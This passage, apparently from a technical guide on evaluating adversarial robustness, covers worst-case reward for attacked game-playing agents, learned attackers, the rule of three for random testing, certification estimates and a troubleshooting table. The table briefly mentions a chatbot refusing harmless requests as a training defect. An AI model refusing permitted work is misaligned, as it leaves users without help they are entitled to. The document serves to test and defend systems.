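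The greedy worst-case reward can also be far lower than the reward under an attack. In Road Runner, an SA-DQN agent scored 44,300 under the gradient attack, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0. The attack may have been weak, or the bounds may have been too loose to show that the disturbances were harmless. The RADIAL agent scored 44,445 under the attack and had a greedy worst-case reward of 45,770, a difference within the sampling error.

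Step-by-step attacks missed much of the possible damage in Bank Heist, so testers should also train attackers that plan ahead, with new ones for each agent. Learned attackers also work for robots with continuous controls, where the greedy test has no list of actions to check. Testers should report the lowest result among several attackers.

### What random tests can show

Random testing is the simplest check when there is no useful bound or attack. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

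$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if 10,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 10,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.047%.

The rule applies only to the distribution from which the trials were drawn. Ten thousand ordinary questions don't measure the failure rate on jailbreaks. The trials must also be independent. If 10,000 prompts are small variations on 100 templates, the test may be little more informative than 100 trials, for which the limit is 3%. Developers who change the model in response to the results need a new sample.

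Testing a sample also gives only an estimate of how many new inputs will have certificates. If 650 of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs have certificates, the share among all inputs from that source is probably between 62% and 68%. A verifier must still check each new input to determine whether it has one. Oikarinen and colleagues call "certified defense", the common name for training on bounds, misleading because the method "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". They also warn that such terms may sound too convincing to people outside the field.

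### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The relaxed loss is low, but attacks succeed | Training exploited something the loss leaves out, or the attack goes beyond the perturbation set used in training | Check that the perturbation sets match; use a tighter loss, or add the successful attacks to training |
| Accuracy under attack is far above certified accuracy | Weak attack, loose bounds or both | Run stronger attacks and a complete verifier; give the bound more weight in training |
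| Attacks without gradients do better than gradient attacks | Gradient masking | Approximate or average the gradients; report the lowest accuracy under any attack |
| Accuracy hardly falls as ε grows | Gradient masking, or an attack that gets stuck | Use more random starts, other step sizes and a different attack loss |
| An attack succeeds on a certified input | A bug, rounding errors or mismatched perturbation sets | Run the failing input through the original network; use a second verifier |
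| The model gives almost the same answer to every input | Bounds too loose early in training, or too much weight on them | Raise ε more slowly; give the ordinary loss more weight |
| A chatbot refuses harmless requests | Perturbations too large, or too little harmless training data | Reduce the radius, change the layer or add harmless requests that look harmful |
| Most of an agent's decisions have certificates, but its reward collapses under attack | The few uncertified decisions come at critical moments | Compute the worst-case reward; train on a loss that accounts for later attacks |
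| An attack leaves an agent's reward unchanged or raises it | The attack changes actions without aiming to reduce the reward | Train an attacker on the total reward |
| Random tests find no failures, but users do | Too few trials, or a different distribution in use | Sample from real use; search for failures as well as sampling |
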